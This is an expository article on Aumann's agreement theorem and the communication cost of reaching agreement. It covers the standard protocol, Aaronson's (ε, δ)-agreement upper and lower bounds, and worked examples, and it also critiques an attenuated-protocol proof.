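# The communication complexity of reaching agreement, and tractable agreement protocols

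## Bayesian agreement and how its cost is measured

Agreement theorems concern people who begin with the same assumptions, see different evidence, and then compare their conclusions. These people are Bayesians, idealised reasoners who assign a probability to every way the world might be and revise those probabilities by the rules of conditional probability whenever they learn something. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians who start from the same probabilities cannot hold different estimates of the same thing once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. Economists soon showed that two such people can reach this common knowledge, and therefore agree, by talking.

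How much two parties must communicate to reach agreement is a separate question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised it in a 2004 blog post, *How Long Until We Get Along?*, and treated it as a problem of communication complexity, the branch of computer science that counts the messages or bits two parties must exchange to complete a task. Since 2024, other computer scientists have designed agreement protocols for parties who do not share a prior (their beliefs before seeing the evidence). These parties include people working with prediction models.

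### States, evidence and common knowledge

A *state of the world* is a complete description of everything relevant to the question. If Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, there are four states: HH, HT, TH and TT. The *common prior* is the probability distribution over all possible states that all parties share before seeing their own evidence. In this example, it assigns probability 1/4 to each state.

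A party's *information partition* divides the states into cells, which are groups of states the party cannot tell apart. Alice sees only the first coin, so her cells are {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. A party's *posterior expectation* is the average of the quantity in question over the party's cell, weighted by the prior. If the quantity is the share of heads and Alice's coin lands heads, she averages 1 and 1/2 to get 3/4. If the quantity is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, the posterior expectation is the posterior probability of the event.

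Each party knows the other's partition, though not which cell the other is in. Aumann argued that this assumption, though it looks strong, loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes what each person learned in it. Aaronson gives the same answer in *The Complexity of Agreement*, but notes that a party whose brain stores n bits would seem to need more than n bits to reason about every condition such a brain could be in. He leaves this puzzle unresolved, and remarks that only a tiny part of what anyone knows is likely to be relevant to a given conversation.

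A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everybody now knows that everybody knows.

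Partitions replace this endless list with a finite construction. It starts with the cell Alice is in, adds every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, then every cell of Alice's that overlaps those, and continues until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state of the resulting set.

### Aumann's theorem

According to the theorem, if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. The proof uses averaging. The set of states just described consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. Because her estimate is common knowledge, it is the same in each of those cells, say 0.3, so the event has probability 0.3 in the set as a whole. The set also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so by the same reasoning the event's probability in the set equals Bob's estimate, which must therefore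 be 0.3. Neither person needs to know anything about what the other has seen. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place.

Most of the dispute about the theorem concerns the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann conceded that his result might count as evidence against that view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly and openly. He thought the evidence was inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias in calculating a posterior. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points out that the proof relies on assumptions missing from the theorem's statement, including that the parties have common knowledge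 of which prior they share and that both update by conditioning on it.

### The standard protocol

Common knowledge of two estimates is hard to achieve, and exchanging the numbers once may not be enough. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the outset. Each person tosses it once in private; one sees heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Now suppose each person makes several tosses without knowing how many the other has made. Someone who sees three heads in four tosses also arrives at 2/3, so the listener can no longer tell from the number how much evidence it is based on. The listener revises, but perhaps not to the same value as the speaker, and they have to announce again.

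Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied two parties who take turns announcing their estimates. The first party announces its current estimate. The second rules out every state in which the first would have announced a different number, recomputes its own estimate from the remaining states, and announces it. The first party then does the same, and so on. In this *standard protocol*, each announcement counts as one message.

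In a simple example, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the event is {3, 4}. Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1. Alice knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she assigns the event probability 1/3, while Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he assigns it probability 1/2.

Alice and Bob can each work out the other's estimate before either speaks. All the states Alice considers possible lie in Bob's first cell, so she knows his estimate is 1/2. Bob cannot tell whether Alice is in her first or second cell, but her estimate is 1/3 in both. The theorem permits them to know each other's estimates and still differ because the estimates are not yet common knowledge. Bob considers state 4 possible. In state 4, Alice would consider states 5 and 6 possible, and in those Bob's estimate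 would be 0, so Bob does not know that Alice knows his estimate. (Aumann gave a four-state example with the same feature.) Overlapping cells connect all nine states, so at the start nothing narrower than the full set of states is common knowledge.

| Message | Announcement | What it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
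| 2 | Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would have announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Bob: 1/3 | nothing | 1 to 3 |

The first two messages rule out only states that Alice and Bob had both already excluded privately, so neither estimate changes. They matter because each party then knows that the other has excluded those states. Alice's second announcement repeats her first, but it gives Bob new information. If the state were 4, Bob's announcement of 1/2 would have eliminated states 5 and 6 for Alice, and she would have been certain of the event. Since she still says 1/3, Bob can rule out state 4, and his estimate falls to 1/3. Any further messages would repeat that number.

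Bob uses Alice's number to infer what she saw, and the two never simply average their numbers. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, Wei Dai objects that this makes the procedure brittle for people, because the inference fails unless each party knows the other's partition exactly and knows that the other knows its own. He thinks two people would do better to share their evidence.

For idealised parties, the protocol must end if the number of states is finite. Each message may rule out some of the states still consistent with everything said so far. If two messages in a row rule out none, then each party's estimate is the same in all the remaining states, so both estimates are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. Until then, at least one of every two consecutive messages rules out a state, so the protocol ends after at most twice as many messages as there are states.

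### What "finite" leaves open

That limit is of little use, because if Alice and Bob each hold thirty independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2^60 states, more than a billion billion. A listener also can't tell from a conversation how close it is to ending. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n there is a case in which both parties repeat the same two conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Four decades later, their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) proved that any finite sequence of alternating opinions can begin a perfectly rational dialogue, except that if either party announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one of the paper's constructions, both parties say 1/4 twice each and then both jump to 3/4.

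Aaronson assumes a finite state space on the ground that no physically realistic agent can have more than finitely many possible experiences, though economists have also studied dialogues over infinitely many states. Another idealisation is that messages arrive at predictable times. If delivery times vary unpredictably, even by milliseconds, the contents of a message never become common knowledge in the traditional sense, however many confirmations follow, because the parties never come to know them at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, add such delays to the 1982 dialogue and find that the estimates still become identical. They also propose a looser definition of common knowledge, based on what the sender knows when she sends the message and what the receiver knows when he receives it, and prove an agreement theorem for it. The estimates can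 therefore agree without common knowledge in the traditional sense, which is a reason to measure the length of a conversation by the estimates themselves.

Aaronson remarked that Alice and Bob would obviously agree if they told each other everything they knew, so the theorem matters in practice only if they can stop much sooner. He asked how many messages they need, and whether a party with limited computing power can work out what to say. On the blog he guessed that some cases would require the parties to exchange nearly all their information, which would explain why honest and rational friends disagree, since "they don't have their entire lives to talk to each other". Within a month, he had disproved this guess for approximate agreement in *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (Aaronson 2004). The question about computing power is just as serious, because a party with 10,000 bits of relevant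 knowledge would have to represent and update a distribution over 2^10,000 states.

### Agreement within ε, with probability 1 − δ

Exact agreement is a demanding goal, and for practical purposes an odd one, since few people care whether two estimates differ in the fifth decimal place. Aaronson replaces it with *(ε, δ)-agreement*: the estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. In symbols, with E_A(ω) and E_B(ω) for the two parties' current estimates when the true state is ω, and D for the common prior, the condition is

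Pr over ω from D [ |E_A(ω) − E_B(ω)| > ε ] ≤ δ.

He regards this as more fundamental than exact agreement. The world would look very different if any two people could talk for an hour and, at least three times in four, come within 1/4 of each other on the probability of a large rise in sea level.

The probability is over the shared prior, so the guarantee can hold even when the estimates are far apart in the actual state. In the nine-state example with ε = 0.1, the estimates differ by more than ε in six states before anyone speaks, in four after two messages, and in none after three. Alice and Bob therefore (0.1, 1/2)-agree after the second message, even though their estimates in state 1, the actual state, are still 1/3 and 1/2. Gaps can also widen along the way. In state 4, the second message would have moved Alice's estimate to 1 and left Bob's at 1/2, increasing the gap from 1/6 to 1/2.

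The guarantee may be worthless if the common prior is badly wrong, since the true state could be one of the few that both parties thought negligible. Aaronson says it seems difficult to prove anything in that case. He also conjectures that guaranteeing agreement within ε in every state would sometimes require a number of bits proportional to n. He says an (ε, δ)-agreement protocol lets both parties start the conversation expecting to agree, unlike most opponents in an argument.

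### Matching each other and matching the outcome

In ordinary communication complexity, the task is different. Alice holds an n-bit string x, Bob holds an n-bit string y, and they must compute some function f(x, y) correctly. Sending n bits always suffices, because Alice can send x to Bob, who can then compute f(x, y). For a function chosen at random, they also need on the order of n bits, even to get within 1/10 of the right value with high probability.

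In an agreement problem, the parties' estimates only need to match each other. Suppose each party holds one random bit and the question is whether the two bits are equal. Both estimates are 1/2, so the parties agree without communicating, whereas one of them would have to learn the other's bit to compute the answer. Agreement can also take more communication than computing the answer. Exact agreement can take 2n bits, n in each direction, because both parties must arrive at the value. Each estimate must be the one that the party's evidence supports; otherwise the parties could always settle on 1/2 and the problem would be trivial.

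Later work on agreement relies on two measures that, unlike this definition, refer to what actually happens. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the cases in which the forecaster says v, the outcomes average v. For example, out of 100 days with a 70 per cent forecast of rain, it rains on 70. Alice's opening estimate in the nine-state example is calibrated, since she says 1/3 in six states and the event holds in two of them. A party with no information who said 2/9 in every state would also be calibrated.

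*Squared error* distinguishes the two. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 therefore scores 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it stays dry. Averaged over the nine states, the ignorant party's error is about 0.173. Alice's is 0.148 and Bob's is 0.111 before the conversation, and both are 0.074 afterward.

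## Why a short conversation is enough

Aaronson proved (Theorem 5) that the standard protocol brings two parties to (ε, δ)-agreement within 1/(δε²) messages, for every common prior and every quantity between 0 and 1. (Other quantities can be rescaled to fit that range.) This limit doesn't depend on n, the number of bits of evidence each party holds, so it is the same whether each knows ten relevant facts or ten billion. The proof is short and starts from a fact about how Bayesian estimates change.

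### Nobody can announce the next disagreement

A Bayesian's expectation of her own future estimate equals her present estimate. If Alice puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent but expects the evening forecast to move her to 70 on average, she already has grounds for saying 70. Whatever she learns will split her cell into smaller cells, and her new estimate will be the average over the one she ends up in. If these possible estimates are weighted by the probability of each smaller cell, their average is the average over her original cell, which is her present estimate.

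In *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002), the economist Robin Hanson used the same reasoning to show that if people share a common prior, none of them can publicly predict the direction in which another will disagree with them. This holds at any point in a conversation, even if people receive new private evidence, which can prevent their opinions from ever converging.

Aaronson illustrates how strange this is with an example in which Bob says there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90 per cent. In an ordinary argument, she might hope to move him to 10 or 15 per cent. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect him to move to 90 per cent on average, though he may end up at 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows. This is because Alice had heard Bob's estimate before she gave hers, so she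 had already taken into account what she could learn from it, and Bob knows that she had.

Hanson's word "publicly" is needed because the average has to cover every state in which Alice would have announced the same number, including states that she can privately rule out. In the nine-state example, she announces 1/3 in states 1 to 6. Bob's estimate is then 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, which averages to 1/3. But in state 1 Alice knows privately that his estimate is 1/2, so she can predict that it will be higher than hers. If she told him so, he could infer that she was in her first cell, and his estimate would fall to 1/3, ending the disagreement. Aaronson words his version of the rule as if it also covered Alice's private expectation, which this example contradicts, but his proof needs only the public average.

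### Each disagreement adds to the mean square

Progress can be measured by the average of a party's squared estimates over all states, which rises as the party learns more. A party with no evidence gives the same estimate in every state, while a well-informed party gives high estimates in some states and low ones in others, and that spread raises the average of the squares. The plain average of the estimates wouldn't work, because it never changes. In the nine-state example, it is 2/9 for both parties throughout.

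Let E be one party's estimate, and let E′ be an estimate by someone who knows E. This could be the other party after hearing E, or the same party later on. All means are over the common prior. Among the states where E has a particular value, say 0.9, E′ averages 0.9, for the reason just given. Multiplying E′ by E therefore gives the same mean as multiplying E by itself:

mean(E · E′) = mean(E²).

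Expanding the squared difference and substituting gives

mean((E′ − E)²) = mean(E′²) − 2 mean(E · E′) + mean(E²) = mean(E′²) − mean(E²).

The mean squared estimate thus rises by exactly the mean squared change. This is Proposition 4 in Aaronson's paper, and he uses it throughout. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) call the same relation a martingale energy identity (a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value). They use it to show that their method for condensing two parties' evidence stops after a limited number of steps.

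To prove the theorem, suppose Alice has just announced her estimate and Bob has updated on it. Bob knows her estimate, so the identity applies with E as her estimate and E′ as his. If they have not reached (ε, δ)-agreement, their estimates differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, so the mean squared difference is more than δε². The mean square of Bob's estimate therefore exceeds that of Alice's by more than δε². Bob then announces his estimate and Alice updates. If they still have not reached agreement, the mean square of her new estimate exceeds that of his by more than δε².

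Each message sent during disagreement thus puts the mean square of the listener's estimate more than δε² above that of the speaker's. Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, their mean squares cannot exceed 1, so this can happen fewer than 1/(δε²) times.

In the nine-state example, the mean square is 2/27 for Alice's opening estimate, 3/27 for Bob's after he hears it, and 4/27 for Alice's after she hears his. Each increase of 1/27 equals the mean squared gap between the speaker's estimate and the listener's updated estimate. Alice's second announcement brings Bob's mean square to 4/27 as well, because the two estimates are now equal in every state. In state 1 neither party's estimate changed during the first two messages, but the rising average over all nine states shows that they were making progress.

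Squared error gives another way to see why disagreement can't last. The listener could always copy the speaker's number, and a Bayesian departs from it only when other evidence gives a reason to. Averaged over the prior, the listener's squared error is then smaller than the speaker's by exactly the mean squared gap between their numbers. As long as the two keep disagreeing, their average squared error therefore keeps falling, and it can't fall below zero.

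The argument requires that, among the cases in which one party says v, the other's next estimates average v. It does not depend on the number of states or the amount of evidence. Calibration is a condition of the same kind, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) uses it to obtain similar bounds without a common prior. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) extends the result from squared distance to other measures of disagreement, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

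### The random walk

Aaronson also explains the proof informally. While the parties disagree by about ε, each message moves the listener to a number about ε above or below the one just announced, and nobody can predict which from public information. The announcements form a random walk that is equally likely to step up or down, with barriers at 0 and 1 because a party who is certain of the answer cannot become more certain.

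A random walk moves away from its starting point slowly because most of its steps cancel out. A walk that starts at 1/2 and moves in steps of 0.1 needs five more steps in one direction than in the other to reach 0 or 1, which takes 25 steps on average. Halving the step size quadruples the average number of steps, so this number grows with 1/ε². The factor 1/δ allows for conversations in which the estimates are usually close already and steps of size ε are rare.

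People seldom argue like Bayesians with a common prior. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) describes a friend who voices a liberal opinion, hears a more conservative reply and answers again. Almost anyone would bet that the friend's new opinion will still be the more liberal of the two, but if both were Bayesians with a common prior, nobody could count on that. The closest thing he has seen to such a conversation is two mathematicians arguing at a blackboard, who may swap sides within five minutes and argue even more furiously. He compares people who gradually move toward each other by trading concessions to people haggling over a price.

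### When to stop

Theorem 5 guarantees that the parties will agree after some message within the limit, though they may disagree again later. In some cases, their estimates nearly match for a long time and then diverge sharply. Deciding to stop can also undo an agreement. In a 2004 talk, Aaronson imagined Alice telling Bob that she now agrees with him and they can stop, and Bob replying that her wish to stop has changed his mind.

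His solution was to choose the last message in advance, at random from the first T = 1/(δε²), so that neither party learns anything from the conversation ending. Let δₜ be the probability that the estimates are more than ε apart after message t. Message t raises the mean square by at least δₜε², and the total increase can't exceed 1, so these probabilities add up to at most 1/ε². Their average over the T messages is therefore at most 1/(Tε²), which equals δ. So when the conversation stops, the estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

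The same sum limits the number of messages that leave the parties short of (ε, δ)-agreement to fewer than 1/(δε²), however long they talk. This bound still allows rare disagreements much later in the conversation. Bedaywi and colleagues study a game in which the parties hold whole numbers from 1 to k that differ by at most one, and each repeatedly announces whether the numbers are more likely to be equal or different. Their announcements soon match, but the expected time until the announcements can no longer change grows in proportion to k.

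### Charlie and the two-bit messages

The number of messages can understate how much information the parties exchange, because each estimate is a real number whose digits can carry any amount of information. For example, if the parties are estimating the average of two long numbers, one held by each, Alice's exact estimate reveals her whole number in a single message. Aaronson therefore designed a second protocol, in which each message is one of three words.

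The protocol uses an imaginary observer called Charlie, who has the same prior as Alice and Bob and hears everything they say but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob know everything Charlie knows, so both can work out his current estimate. On her turn, Alice uses two bits to say "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob follows the same rule.

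In the nine-state example with ε = 0.1, one-word messages have the same effect as the exact numbers did in the original conversation. Charlie starts at 2/9. In state 1 Alice's estimate is 1/3, so she says "high". This rules out states 7 to 9 and moves Charlie to 1/3. Bob, at 1/2, also says "high", and Charlie moves to 1/2. Alice is still at 1/3, so she now says "low", which rules out state 4 and brings both Bob and Charlie to 1/3. Bob says "medium", and all three estimates match.

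Words can't always replace numbers so neatly, but by Theorem 6 the parties still reach (ε, δ)-agreement after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²). The proof follows the mean squares of all three estimates. If Alice and Bob are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, then at least one of them is more than ε/2 from Charlie with probability at least δ/2. Suppose it is Alice's turn to speak. There are three possibilities:

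- **Alice is far from Charlie.** With probability at least δ/2 she says "high" or "low". After "high", Charlie's new estimate is an average of numbers that all exceed his old one by more than ε/4, so he moves up by more than ε/4. "Low" moves him down in the same way. His mean square rises by more than (δ/2)(ε/4)², or δε²/32.
- **Bob is far from Charlie and stays far after Alice speaks.** If they are still more than ε/4 apart with probability at least δ/4, Bob's next message moves Charlie, whose mean square rises by more than δε²/64.
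- **Bob was far from Charlie, but Alice's message closed the gap.** Then Bob or Charlie must have moved by more than ε/8 with probability greater than δ/8, and the mean square of whichever one moved rises by more than δε²/512.

So each message from Alice raises one of the three mean squares by at least δε²/512, either immediately or after Bob's reply. No mean square can exceed 1, so Alice can send at most 3 × 512/(δε²) messages before the parties agree. Counting Bob's messages doubles this to 3072/(δε²). Aaronson says he did not try to reduce the constant.

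In his earlier talk, Aaronson sketched a version with one-bit messages. Alice and Bob speak at the same time, and each reports only whether their estimate is at least as high as the observer's.

### What the bounds amount to

The first bound is small enough for a real conversation. For estimates within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.9, it is 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages. In an interview, *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, Aaronson gave the same figure and said the number would probably be much smaller in practice.

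The bound can also be divided by four, from 1,000 messages to 250. Aaronson points out that the variance of the estimates can never exceed 1/4. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and the mean never changes, so the mean square can rise by at most 1/4 over the whole conversation.

| ε | δ | Exact estimates: 1/(δε²) | Exact estimates, using the limit of 1/4 | Two-bit messages: 3072/(δε²) |
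|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 | 16 | 196,608 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 250 | 3,072,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 12,288,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 3,072,000,000 |

The first row is the standard in Aaronson's sea-level example. Sixteen exact announcements would fit easily into an hour's conversation.

The guarantee for two-bit messages is much weaker in practice. With ε and δ both at 0.1, it allows about 3.1 million messages, or 6.1 million bits. If each party holds n bits of evidence, exchanging all of it takes 2n bits, so the guarantee improves on that only when n is more than about 3.1 million, roughly the plain text of a short novel. People know far more than that, but perhaps not about the question under discussion.

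Much of this total comes from the loose constant. Aaronson gives another version in which the parties round their estimates and add a little random noise. It needs at most 2/(δε²) messages. At the same settings, that is 2,000 messages of 12 bits each, or 24,000 bits, which is less than a full exchange would take once each party holds more than 12,000 bits. These figures are all upper limits, so they don't establish how many messages the hardest cases require.

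### Unlucky states and wrong priors

(ε, δ)-agreement allows the parties to remain far apart in some states. Aaronson says it is easy to construct a case in which the two-bit protocol needs a number of bits proportional to n in some state. He conjectured that in some cases every protocol needs that many, but left the question open.

A shared prior that is wrong about the world can make such states common. The harm depends on the size of the error. Suppose no state is more than K times as likely in reality as the prior implies. Then the real probability that the estimates fail to match is at most Kδ, and the parties can restore the original guarantee by aiming for δ/K, which multiplies the limit on messages by K. If K is 2, the limit doubles. But if the prior gives a probability of one in a billion to a state that is in fact certain, K is a billion, and the limit at ε = δ = 0.1 rises from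 a thousand messages to a trillion.

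## How close the message bound is to the best possible

The bound of 1/(δε²) messages is an upper limit, and a better protocol might need far fewer. A lower bound is a proof that, in at least one case, the parties can't agree with fewer messages than a given number. Aaronson proved a lower bound for the standard protocol that nearly matches the upper limit. His lower bound for all protocols is much weaker, so the number of messages the best protocol needs could fall anywhere in a wide range.

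### What every protocol has to spend

Suppose Alice holds x and Bob holds y, each drawn at random from the integers 1 to 2^n. They are estimating (x + y)/2^(n+1). Alice knows x but can only guess y from what Bob has told her, so her estimate is (x + her guess at y)/2^(n+1). Bob's estimate is (y + his guess at x)/2^(n+1).

For the two estimates to match exactly, Bob's error about x must equal Alice's error about y for every pair of numbers still consistent with the conversation. Bob's error depends only on x and Alice's only on y, so they can be equal for every pair only if both are constant. Bob must then know x, and Alice must know y. This requires n bits from each party, as many as sending their entire number.

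Approximate agreement on the same quantity is far cheaper, but it still has a price, which Aaronson finds by counting (Proposition 3). If Alice has sent t bits, she has sent one of at most 2^t possible sequences. Take a sequence that has probability p. It leaves Bob with p × 2^n possible values of x. His estimate is within ε of hers only if x falls in a window of about 4ε × 2^n values, and the chance of that is at most 4ε/p. Multiplying by p, the chance that she sends this sequence in the first place, shows that each sequence adds at most 4ε to the overall probability of agreement. All the sequences together add at most 4ε × 2^t. To bring this up to 1 − δ, Alice must send at least

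log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits,

and the same goes for Bob.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is five bits from each party. The count is almost exact for this quantity, because if both parties send the first six binary digits of their numbers, their estimates always come within 0.01 of each other. Halving ε requires one more bit from each party but quadruples the upper bound of 1/(δε²).

Both parties may have to speak even when they want only rough agreement. Suppose Alice knows x and Bob knows y, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they want to estimate (2x + y)/3. If only Alice reveals her bit, Bob can compute the exact value, but Alice's estimate is still off by 1/6. If only Bob reveals his, Bob's estimate is off by 1/3.

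### A quantity that keeps the standard protocol going

The previous section compared the announcements to a random walk with steps of about ε. To show that the standard protocol can really take nearly 1/ε² messages, Aaronson built a quantity for which such a walk takes place (Theorem 7). Alice holds x₁, x₂, … up to xₙ, and Bob holds y₁, y₂, … up to yₙ. Each of these is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The quantity is

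F = 1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + y₂x₃ + … + xₙyₙ),

cut off at 0 or 1 if the sum strays outside that range.

Every product combines one of Alice's bits with one of Bob's. A party who doesn't know both factors must treat the product as 0, its average. At the start Alice can evaluate only the first term, x₁, and Bob can evaluate nothing, so their estimates are 2ε apart. Her announcement reveals x₁. Bob can now add that term, which alone would close the gap, but he also adds x₁y₁, which she can't yet evaluate, so their estimates are again 2ε apart. When he announces his new estimate, she learns y₁ and adds x₁y₁, but she can then evaluate y₁x₂ as well.

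The table shows the start of such a conversation for ε = 0.02, with x₁ = y₁ = x₂ = +1 and y₂ = x₃ = −1.

| Message | Listener learns | Newly unlocked term | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | | | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1. Alice: 0.54 | x₁ = +1 | x₁y₁ = +1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 2. Bob: 0.58 | y₁ = +1 | y₁x₂ = +1 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 3. Alice: 0.62 | x₂ = +1 | x₂y₂ = −1 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
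| 4. Bob: 0.58 | y₂ = −1 | y₂x₃ = +1 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The gap is 0.04, or 2ε, after every message, and it stays there until the parties have exchanged all 2n bits.

Adding bits can't make the conversation arbitrarily long, because F has to stay between 0 and 1. After m terms, the sum is typically about 2ε√m away from its starting point of 1/2. This distance reaches 1/4 after about 1/(64ε²) terms, or roughly 156 when ε is 0.01. Aaronson uses somewhat fewer terms, so that both estimates very probably stay between 1/4 and 3/4 throughout, where the cut-off hardly affects them. This lowers the bound by a factor of about log(1/ε). For δ = 1/2, the standard protocol therefore needs on the order of 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) messages.

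This nearly settles how the standard protocol's worst case grows as ε shrinks, but not the actual number of messages. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 1/2, even the sharper upper bound allows 5,000. The theorem also doesn't explain the factor 1/δ in the upper bound, because its lower bound hardly changes as δ shrinks.

Aaronson used a similar chain of products in his February 2004 talk. He could then prove a bound of order 1/ε² only for the version with one-bit messages. For exact announcements he could prove only 1/ε, and he didn't know whether the difference was a technicality. He also conjectured that no protocol beats the standard one, but by the time he wrote the paper he had concluded that this was false.

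### Why it can help to fade out

When the parties in this example stop talking, they are still 2ε apart because of the last bit revealed. The listener multiplies that bit by one of their own, and the speaker can't evaluate the product. If the last bit had carried half the weight, the product would have been half as large. This suggests giving each successive bit slightly less weight than the one before, until the weight reaches zero.

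Suppose Bob counts xᵢ with weight wᵢ, Alice counts yᵢ with the same weight, and the weights fall gradually from 1 to 0. The product xᵢyᵢ then has weight wᵢ in both estimates, so it doesn't contribute to the gap. The product yᵢ₋₁xᵢ has weight wᵢ₋₁ in Alice's estimate and wᵢ in Bob's, so it contributes 2ε times the drop from wᵢ₋₁ to wᵢ.

These contributions have random signs, so the mean squared gap is the sum of their squares. An abrupt stop is a single drop from 1 to 0 and gives a mean squared gap of 4ε². If the parties spread the drop over k equal steps, each step contributes (2ε/k)², and the total is 4ε²/k. The typical gap shrinks from 2ε to 2ε/√k.

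Aaronson's *attenuated protocol* is meant to produce these weights by adding noise. For each i from 1 to k, Alice sends xᵢ with probability 1 − i/k and the result of a coin flip otherwise. Bob does the same with yᵢ. No bit depends on a reply, so each party can send all k bits in one message. The weight of bit i should be 1 − i/k, the probability that it gets through. The paper prints the weights as i/k, which would make the noisiest bits count most, but this slip doesn't change the size of the gap the paper calculates. By this reasoning, 8 ln(2/δ) bits from each party are enough however small ε is. For δ = 1/2, that is about 11 bits each.

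The calculation has a more serious flaw. It gives the listener the true bit multiplied by its weight, but the listener has only the noisy bit, which may be wrong. Alice computes her version of xᵢyᵢ from her true bit and Bob's noisy one, while Bob uses his true bit and her noisy one, so the two versions don't cancel. Each such product adds 2w²(1 − w²) × 4ε² to the mean squared gap, where w is the weight, and the other products add similar amounts. With 11 bits from each party, the typical (root-mean-square) gap is about 4.9ε, compared with 2ε if Alice and Bob had said nothing. Sending more bits widens the gap. The printed proof therefore doesn't establish Aaronson's claim that two short messages are enough for every δ, though a different protocol might.

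A much smaller amount of communication does work for δ = 1/2. The following version isn't in the paper, but it can be checked by hand. Alice sends x₁, substituting a coin flip with probability 1/3. Bob sends y₁, substituting a coin flip with probability 2/3, and they stop. Writing X and Y for the bits as received, their estimates are

Alice: 1/2 + 2ε[x₁ + (1/3)Y(x₁ + x₂)]

Bob: 1/2 + 2ε[(2/3)X(1 + y₁)].

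Going through the combinations shows that the gap is 2ε/3 with probability 37/72, or about 51 per cent, and at least 2ε otherwise. (The cut-off at 0 and 1 makes almost no difference this early.) So two one-bit messages bring the parties to (ε, 1/2)-agreement on a quantity for which the standard protocol needs nearly 1/ε² messages. Aaronson was therefore right that the standard protocol isn't always the best, although his proof needs repair.

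The quantity in Theorem 7 is also limited because its definition depends on ε, so showing that closer agreement is hard requires a new example. Theorem 8 gives a single quantity that is hard at every level of precision, down to a limit set by n. It uses the same chain of products, but the i-th pair of terms is smaller than the first by a factor of i^(1/(2 − γ)), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. The terms stay larger than ε for on the order of 1/ε^(2 − γ) steps, and the standard protocol needs about that many messages to reach (ε, 1/2)-agreement. With γ = 0.1, it needs on the order of 1/ε^1.9 messages.

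Aaronson states that the attenuated protocol handles this quantity with two messages of order 1/ε bits each. This fits the reasoning about weights. The squares of the terms now have a finite sum, so fading out over k bits would leave a gap of order 1/k. But he only sketches the proof and refers back to Theorem 7 for the rest, so this half of the result has the same flaw.

### The range that remains

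| Goal | Some cases need at least | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 2n bits | 2n bits |
| (ε, δ)-agreement, standard protocol | order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) messages | 1/(δε²) messages |
| (ε, δ)-agreement, best protocol | order log(1/ε) bits | order 1/(δε²) bits |
| Agreement within ε in every state | order n bits (conjectured) | 2n bits |

The two bounds on how many bits the best protocol needs are very far apart. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, some cases need ten bits in total, by the counting argument. The lowest general upper bound comes from the version with rounded and slightly noisy estimates, which allows 200,000 messages of 16 bits each, or 3.2 million bits. The growth rates matter more than these figures. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes three or four more bits from each party if the number of bits needed grows like log(1/ε), but multiplies that number by a hundred if it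 grows like 1/ε².

Aaronson left open whether any case forces every protocol to use a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε. The usual hard problems of communication complexity, such as computing a random yes-or-no function, don't help because both parties start with estimates very close to 1/2, so they already nearly agree. The chain of products forces a long conversation under the standard protocol, but two noisy bits are enough for agreement when δ is 1/2. A proof would need an example where no protocol can shorten the conversation, even by hiding part of the evidence.

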